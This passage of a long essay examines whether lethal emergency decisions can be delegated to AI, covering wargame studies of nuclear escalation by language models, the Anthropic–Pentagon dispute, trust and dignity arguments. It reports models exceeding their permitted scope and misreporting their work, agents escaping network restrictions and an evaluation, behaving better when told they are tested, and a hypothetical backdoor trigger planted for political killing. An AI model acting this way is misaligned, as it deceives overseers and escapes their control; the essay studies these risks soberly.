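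### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a fixed deadline between 12 and 20 turns. The models' results against each other differed greatly between the two sets of games.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
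| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Deadlines changed Claude's behaviour little. With or without one, its most forceful action in a typical game was a threat to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 changed much more, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one.

In one game, GPT-5.2 was competing for mineral deposits, and whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. Behind on the last turn, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike, and won. In another game, where its government faced overthrow, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often threatening more than it did, and then ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes to strategic nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional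 attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats.

These are small numbers. Suppose deadlines made no difference, and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games against other models. The chance that it would have lost all four games without a deadline is

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 3%.

So luck is an unlikely explanation, but a possible one. A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the imminent first strike and the threatened overthrow. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

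The deadline also made a last-minute strike unusually attractive, because nothing happened after the game ended. GPT-5.2 may simply have been playing the game well. A real country that used nuclear weapons to win a mineral deposit would face retaliation, fallout and the reaction of the rest of the world.

That is only partly reassuring for a system meant to make hurried decisions. Its instructions would probably resemble those in the deadline games, with a time limit, a threat to survival, and a warning that hesitation could be fatal. Engineers who had watched only GPT-5.2's slower games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and could then have installed it to make decisions under deadlines, when it was not cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. There is also a risk that people will rely on AI most when time is short.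 Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects extremely short timelines to give military planners stronger incentives to do so.

Six turns before its strikes in the overthrow game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and a threat to its existence might bias it towards worst-case interpretations, but it still went ahead with them. In the other game that ended in accidental all-out war, it had chosen the action just below strategic nuclear war, a final warning with forces prepared to launch. When a model stops only one step short of catastrophe, a garbled message or a mistake by the people carrying out the order can be enough to cause it.

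### A benchmark without a game to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) instead tested eight models on separate multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory to win. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and an AI model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or use of nuclear force. The other 75 covered arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries in the same situation and sometimes added sentences that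 raised the pressure. Every model answered each version five times, with the options in a random order, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

The questions had no correct answers because experts disagree about them. The main measure for the crises was the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario weighted equally. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and almost all of those answers were threats. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

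These results are very different from those of Payne's tournament, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. The difference suggests that the tournament's high rates of nuclear use came partly from its long contests and the way the program awarded territory. The results also weaken the idea that models cannot choose restraint, since Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

Gemini had the highest rate of recommending nuclear weapons, at 1.9%, which is still high for an action this serious. If a country consulted such a model in 50 similar crises, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons would be 1 − 0.981^50, or about 62%. A system with decision authority would carry out a bad recommendation that an adviser could have caught.

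The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The tests used a setting that allows some randomness. Engineers could turn it down to make a model's answers more consistent, but that would not make them better. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, while Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

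Changing the country that the model advised had a large effect. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences may be appropriate. When models advised China, for example, they sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

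Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five. Caution in one area did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven.

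### The same decision in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether a model's decision depends on the language of the question. The decision should not change, since the facts are the same.

Nine models from six companies advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent had written the first nine rounds, so every model received the same history for a given scenario. Each model made a single decision in the tenth and final round, where it could choose any level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that would eliminate Beta). The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

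In the three versions, Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or winning so comfortably that it did not need to launch. Each model made each decision 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the launch rates when Alpha was winning.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
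| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Japanese also made some Claude models more restrained in the other versions. When the two sides were level, Sonnet launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched 90% of the time in English and 43% in Japanese. But switching from English did not always reduce launches. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese when it was already winning. Opus never launched in English when the sides were level, but it did so in 30% of the Portuguese runs. If a model never launched in 30 runs, its true launch rate is probably below about 10%, but not necessarily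 zero.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although it added no information about the crisis.

In Japanese, Sonnet often wrote about moral costs and civilian lives. In English, it was more likely to treat a launch as a way to remove uncertainty. In the winning scenario, it launched in 1 of the 13 English answers that used moral language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have influenced the models' training. This is plausible but hard to check, and the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. A Claude model translated the prompts, so differences in wording could explain part of the effect. They could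 not explain all of it, because the prompt with Japanese reasoning was otherwise the same English text.

### Newer models and the problem of testing them

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can run and publish studies like these. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic had reached version 5.5 by November 2026. Newer models might have better judgement than the ones tested.

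The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), which covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The question gave high or low values for the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half the trials, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

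That sentence reduced the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12. This shift came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support, not from all of them giving more weight to civilian deaths.

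Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, but a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, which makes it harder to certify one for use in a crisis. Presenting a crisis as a game might make a model behave worse. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A simulation could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

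A more informal experiment suggests that even the latest models can be swayed by nationality when it should not matter. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the people near the battery were American, 13 when they were French, and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. This is one scenario on a personal website, so it is weak evidence about the models in general. Still, a system whose decision in the city case depended on the residents' nationality would be indefensible.

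It may also be hard to notice when a model's reasoning has gone wrong. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 did so only very slightly. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, had the highest escalation score but told few detectable lies. It justified its actions in respectable legal language, so a monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed the problem.

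League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players leading two nuclear-armed countries. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argues that nobody knows why models escalate and that researchers should find out. The cause could be the models' training, their instructions or the rules of the game, and each would need a different remedy.

These experiments do not establish that AI is more willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but they used older models and offered no nuclear options. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people. The rate at which a model chooses nuclear weapons also differs between experiments. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's trials in every version and language, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the benchmark.

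The evidence that a model's decision can change for poor reasons is much stronger. The researchers compared each model with itself, so this evidence doesn't depend on a realistic simulation or a comparison with people. The same model could reach a different decision when they changed the language, told it that it was being tested, or asked again. Newer models may be less sensitive to some of these changes, but Chupilkin's results give little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

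Engineers building a system for the city case could fix the language, the instructions and the model version, then test that exact combination thousands of times. This would remove some of the variation. But the rest of the prompt, including the city's name, the sensor reports and the time remaining, would depend on the emergency, and some of it would probably be unlike anything in the tests.

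## Whose judgement the system carries out, and who could trust it

An automated system carries out choices that people made earlier, so saying afterwards that "the computer decided" leaves those people out. Officials set the threshold, scientists chose the data the system learned from, and a company trained the model that reads the reports.

It can be reasonable to have other people make judgements in advance. Judges apply laws that legislators wrote years before, and most people prefer that to letting each judge do as she likes. But a defendant can look up who passed the law, and a judge can notice when a case is one the legislators never imagined. With software, it can be hard to trace a choice to anyone, and some of the people who made the choices may not have realised they were making them.

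### Who decides what

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Example in the city case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and threshold | Ministers, officials and their advisers | The aim is to minimise deaths, and 90% confidence is enough |
| Data | Scientists, contractors, and whoever buys and places the sensors | Which real and simulated outbreaks the system learns from |
| Training | The model's developer | How readily the model obeys, objects or refuses |
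| Instructions | The agency that runs the system | How the prompt describes the emergency, and which options it lists |
| Later changes | The developer, the contractor or the agency | A new version of the model, or a lower threshold |

Some of these choices look purely technical. Suppose any single sensor can raise the alarm, and a purchasing officer installs twenty sensors in one city and ten in another, probably thinking the extra sensors will better protect the first city's residents. If the sensors are equally good and false alarms are rare, the first city is about twice as likely to have a false alarm, and therefore to be destroyed by mistake.

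The developer's choices are harder to see. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, trains them to follow a document it calls a constitution. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who described principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. These aims are reasonable, but a government that put such a model in charge of the city case would also be adopting a company's view of how to balance them, without any minister having voted on it. Switching suppliers would not avoid the problem, because every developer trains its models to prefer some answers to others.

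The agency that runs the system then adds its own instructions, which can matter as much as the training. In the simulated crises, changing the language or adding a sentence sometimes altered a model's decision.

Who can alter the system later depends on the technology and the contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement for Claude. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the military's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or see what the military asks it. The model does not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the military and its cloud suppliers test before use. Under an arrangement like this, the agency running the city system could lower the threshold in an afternoon, while the developer would have to wait for the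 next version to make a change.

### The price of a resident's life

The threshold in the city case depends on how much weight the designers give the million residents compared with everyone outside. Let K be the number of people the system would kill, N the number who would die if a real pathogen escaped, and P the chance that the release is real. Assume for simplicity that killing all K people would contain the pathogen. Let w be the number of deaths from disease that the designers consider as bad as one death the state causes.

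Acting costs wK whether or not the alarm is true, and holding back has an expected cost of PN. The system should therefore act when

P > wK / N.

If K is one million, N is 20 million and w is 1, the threshold is 5%, as in the earlier calculation. A designer who thinks that killing someone is ten times as bad as failing to save someone would set w at 10 and get a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 90% implies that w is 18. If w is above 20, the system should never act.

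The 90% threshold therefore combines a forecast with a moral judgement that nobody may have stated. Suppose epidemiologists revise N from 20 million to 100 million and officials leave the threshold alone. The implied w rises from 18 to 90, so the officials have made a resident's life count five times as much without discussing it. Anyone who sees only the 90% can't tell whether the designers were very reluctant to kill or expected a fairly mild pandemic. Recording N and w separately would help, with epidemiologists answering for N and ministers for w.

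Engineers have no special standing to choose w. The residents have the most to lose, but most of them would want w as high as possible. Everyone else, a much larger group, has some interest in keeping it low. A government could also secretly use a lower w for cities that vote for the opposition, and nobody outside the government would notice unless they could examine the settings.

### Choosing a rule when people disagree

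Public opinion gives only partial guidance. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone. Participants chose between two outcomes. For example, the car could stay on course and kill several elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill a younger passenger. Around the world, participants tended to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

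These preferences varied a good deal in strength. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Participants from more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the greater number.

The participants were volunteers who visited a website, and young men were overrepresented. They also judged only accidents that had a handful of victims and whose outcomes were certain, so their answers can't be used to set w. The widespread preference for saving more people gives some support to counting lives, but people who share it could still disagree widely about how many lives would justify killing a bystander.

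Some popular preferences, such as participants' tendency to spare people of higher social status, should not be in the rule. A government can decide what to exclude before holding a vote. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving did this in 2017, when it rejected any choice between victims based on personal features such as age or sex.

A vote can then settle on a stable number, even among people who disagree sharply. Suppose five ministers want thresholds of 5%, 50%, 90%, 99% and 100%, and each prefers figures closer to her own. The middle figure, 90%, beats any alternative by at least three votes to two, because the three ministers at 90% and above would vote against anything lower, and the three at 90% and below would vote against anything higher.

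The result may be stable and still unfair. If 49 million people outside the city can outvote the one million inside it, they can choose a threshold that protects them at the residents' expense. One response is to ask people to choose as if they did not know where they lived, an idea developed in different ways by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. In a country of 50 million, a citizen who might live anywhere has a 2% chance of being in the destroyed city. If a real pathogen would kill 20 million people at random, she has a 40% chance of dying if nobody acts. If she cared only about her own survival, she would want the system to act whenever P was above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%.

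That is the same threshold as when w is 1. But someone who knows she lives in the affected city would never want the system to act, because the strike would certainly kill her and the outbreak might not. The agreement depends on people not knowing where they live, but real people know whether they live next to a major airport or a germ laboratory. Rawls also used the device to argue against sacrificing some people's basic rights for a larger total benefit, so imagining that one might live anywhere does not determine the value of w.

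A fairer vote might require a large majority in every region, and a government could first have a randomly chosen panel of citizens hear the evidence. These procedures would improve the rule, but they might produce no rule if a single large city refused, which would also be informative.

### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over the developer's part in these choices. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

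Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgement that professional troops do.

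He objected to domestic surveillance mainly because AI might be too good at it. A government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better engineering could eventually resolve his concern about weapons, but it would worsen his concern about surveillance.

According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the contract wording on offer would let the safeguards "be disregarded at will". If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed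 less about what Claude should do than about who could later change the limits on its use.

The Pentagon had a serious argument against supplier control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In the city case, it would be unreasonable to spend any of the last few minutes calling a software company.

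The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, and it treated the phone call as an offer to permit exceptions. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should be involved in operational decisions.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

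On 27 August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority ruled for the Pentagon because the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),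 a law firm's analysis, says the Pentagon was concerned that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

There was little evidence that Claude would refuse a request in the middle of a battle. The California court discussed a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in the military contract, so they were only promises by the customer.

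But the general worry is sound, because a model trained to decline some requests may decline one that its makers never considered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable". Another company's model would be unpredictable too, so changing suppliers does little to solve the problem.

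*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the appeals court for treating the mere ability to influence a product as a risk. It asks whether a transport contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk. Seventeen former officials argued in a court filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that the ruling could discourage developers from setting any safeguards.

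The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

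Neither side's preferred arrangement gives the public much say. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its limits could change with its management or finances. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, which was mostly written before these uses were possible, and to the executive's discretion within that law. A company should be free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and a government should be free to buy elsewhere. But the limits on a system that could kill a million people belong in legislation, where neither the company nor the government could quietly drop them.

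### When a model exceeds its authority

A model can depart from its instructions by doing more than anyone authorised, as well as by refusing. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

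OpenAI had also been trying to reduce what it calls model laziness, in which a model stops before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this, but sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

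An emergency system would need some of that persistence, because software that stops when a telephone line is down would be useless in a disaster. But a system that looks for ways around every obstacle may also bypass a safety lock or a minister who hasn't answered. Suppose ministers authorise the city system only to close the roads, and it calculates that closing them will not contain the pathogen. If it is persistent enough and connected to other networks, it might try something they never approved.

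Keeping the system disconnected from weapons, so that it cannot use them even if it disobeys, can also fail. Digital Trends describes an OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, after which OpenAI stopped the training run and paused similar work. In a larger incident, agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

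None of this involved weapons, and GPT-6.1 Astra was meant for ChatGPT and a coding tool. OpenAI also found the problem before release and gave up a launch because of it, which is encouraging. The inaccurate reports may matter most in the case where the system destroys a city. Investigators would want to know what it had detected and why it acted, and much of the evidence would come from the system itself, so they would need separate logs that it could not edit.

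### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trusting someone means depending on her goodwill, which leaves you vulnerable if she has none. Immanuel Kant was so punctual that his neighbours could use his habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed without being betrayed.

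The political scientist Russell Hardin put more weight on interests, arguing in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that I trust you when I believe you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who hopes I will come back has a reason not to cheat me, whether or not she likes me.

On both accounts, people can rely on a program that follows a fixed rule, as they rely on a bridge, but they can't trust the program. Language models are a harder case. The D.C. Circuit quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". If a model did care about the people in the city, Baier's kind of trust might make sense. But a model whose decision depends on the language of the prompt has given little evidence of settled goodwill. Hardin's test is even harder to meet,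 because it isn't clear what a model would lose if people stopped dealing with it.

People can trust the makers and controllers, at least in principle, but in the city case Hardin's account gives the residents very little reason to do so. Officials have reason to stay on good terms with people who can vote, sue or protest, and after the strike the residents can do none of these things. The survivors, whom the strike was meant to protect, still can. They would probably be furious if an inquiry found that the alarm was false, which gives officials some reason to be careful, but the residents' protection then depends on other people's anger.

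Hardin also doubted that most citizens know enough about their government to trust it in his sense. At best, they can expect it to keep behaving as it has before. A system that has never faced a real attack has almost no past behaviour on which they could base that expectation.

### What each party would need to check

Citizens would need to know what the rule is, who chose w, whether the installed software follows the rule, and whether anyone can change it secretly. Inspectors from rival political parties could help detect secret changes by computing a digital fingerprint of the software every month, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the published one. This would expose tampering without disclosing what triggers the system, but the inspectors would have to be sure they were checking the machine actually in charge. They also still wouldn't know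 how the software would behave in an emergency unlike any in its tests.

A commander, by contrast, would need to know when the system will act, when it will refuse, and whether an order that appears to come from it is genuine and lawful. A refusal during a real outbreak and an unauthorised strike would both be disasters for her. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military and its suppliers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work, without Anthropic's supervision. This is a good arrangement, because the commander learns more from how the model behaves than from what its developer intended. But such testing cannot rule out a rare failure.

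A rival state would have little reason to trust anyone's goodwill, though it might rely on a shared interest in avoiding an accidental war. If bombers took off towards a city near its border, it would need to know quickly that it was not the target. It could count aircraft and measure their range, and a hotline would help. Checking software is much harder, because even a state that handed over its code could install something else the next day. If the system were built for nuclear retaliation, the rival would also need to be confident that a false alarm could not set it off.

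Citizens and rivals want openness about the system, but the commander wants to keep its trigger secret so that nobody can set it off by faking an attack. Independent inspectors could reduce the conflict between citizens and the commander, but it is harder to see who could do the same for two hostile states.

### Loyalty and the power to refuse

In the worst case, the people who control the system are the danger. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

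The argument starts from the fact that rulers need help. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators depend on others, because force requires soldiers and government requires civil servants. These people can refuse, delay or leak. If AI systems do their work, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation. The research organisation behind the report, Forethought, lists three risk factors:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.
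- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities most useful for a coup.

As a rough illustration, suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If 50 copies of one model replace them and a shared loyalty determines all their answers, the chance of any refusal is still 5%, or zero if someone has trained the model not to refuse.

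Human refusal is much less dependable than 92% suggests. People watch what their colleagues do, and a commander can replace someone who refuses. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. Subordinates can also refuse when they shouldn't. If the pathogen in the city case were real and only killing could contain it, a bomber crew that refused would be responsible for millions of deaths.

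Still, a ruler who cannot be sure who will refuse an order may never give it, and this deterrent is hard to reproduce.

A hidden loyalty would be worse than an open one. Someone with access to the training process might teach the city system to behave perfectly until it receives a particular phrase, which would make it report a 90% chance of a release wherever that person's opponents had gathered. To everyone else, the deaths would look like the tragic result of a real alarm. If the phrase turned up in one random test in a million, testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An insider could easily choose a phrase that would never turn up by chance.

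Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee these companies more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is probably the most practical safeguard for the city case, because if all the models had to agree, an insider who had corrupted one company's model would have to corrupt the others too.

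The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and a coup would also need working machines to replace soldiers. A system for ordering one lethal act needs much less, so it could remove the people most likely to object long before AI could run an army or a civil service.

Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the lost protection. But in the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon saw a model that declines certain orders as a risk to its operations, while someone worried about coups would see it as a safeguard. Both have a point, and much depends on who writes the list of orders to refuse. If the legislature wrote it and courts could interpret it, the model would enforce public law. If a company wrote it, the company would have a small veto over the state. If the president could rewrite it,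 it would offer no protection against the president.

### An agreed rule or a leader's will

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer an automated rule to a president. A president with ten minutes to decide may be frightened or badly advised, and her children may live in the city. She might choose which city to sacrifice based on which one voted for her. A rule that legislators had debated in public, with the same w for every city, would treat people more equally, and residents would have had a chance to argue against it. This would give the rule a legitimacy that a leader's improvised decision in a crisis would lack.

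However, this advantage comes from the rule, and a person can apply a rule too. The law could forbid an official to act below the agreed threshold and require her to record her reasons for any decision above it. Automation would add speed and remove the chance that she disobeys. Removing that chance matters to people who fear she would lose her nerve, but it also removes the person who might notice a fraud.

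An automated rule would still leave room for a leader's will. Someone would have to decide when to switch the system on, which version of the model to install and how to describe the emergency to it. A president who could not change the 90% figure might be able to change the sensors' settings, or appoint the person who does. The public would have to control the whole arrangement for it to deserve the legitimacy of the public debate, but much of it would be secret.

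Legislators also learn from mistakes. If an automatic quarantine twice closed a city's roads needlessly, they could raise the threshold for triggering it, and the city's residents would be among those demanding the change. With a lethal system, the first mistake would kill the people who had the most reason to demand a change.

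## Whether killing may be delegated to a machine at all

Some people would refuse to let an automated system kill anyone even if the legislature had agreed on a rule for the city case, inspectors had verified the software, and the system never made a mistake. They may think that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim in itself, or that every killing requires a person who can be held responsible for it. Others think that a machine that killed unlawfully less often than soldiers do would be a moral improvement, regardless of what it failed to understand.

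### The argument from dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody may hand the decision to kill to an automated process, however well it performs. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, took up the idea in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, and Heyns (2017) later developed it as an argument about dignity. It now runs through the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. In outline:

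1. Killing a person is permissible only if whoever decides on it can grasp what a human life is, and has weighed the life in question.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. So when a machine decides to kill someone, it wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and a soldier would have fired too.

Asaro argues for the first premise from the laws of war, which require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. He reads these as duties to deliberate, which a correct answer alone does not fulfil. He compares this to a trial, where a defendant has a right to question the rules and how the court applies them. A program that always reached the same verdict as a good judge would still deny her that right.

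Heyns wanted someone to feel the weight of each death when deciding on it. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality", so they should not have power over life and death. If he is right, no amount of technical skill could make up for that lack.

The second premise has become harder to assess. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known program could consider contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Today's language models can at least produce that kind of argument on request. People disagree about whether the models understand what they write, and a model whose decision about a nuclear strike changes with the language of the prompt does not seem to understand well what a life is. But if a later machine did understand, the argument would no longer apply to it, except for the point about mortality.

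The first premise is hard to reconcile with the use of ordinary weapons. A gunner who shells a map square 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the particular people in it. If deciding to attack the square is enough, then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there for an hour also meets the requirement. Otherwise, much normal artillery fire is wrong by the same argument. Asaro asks for an informed human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force. A single barrage comes closer to that than a weapon that searches for targets for a week, but the difference is one of degree.

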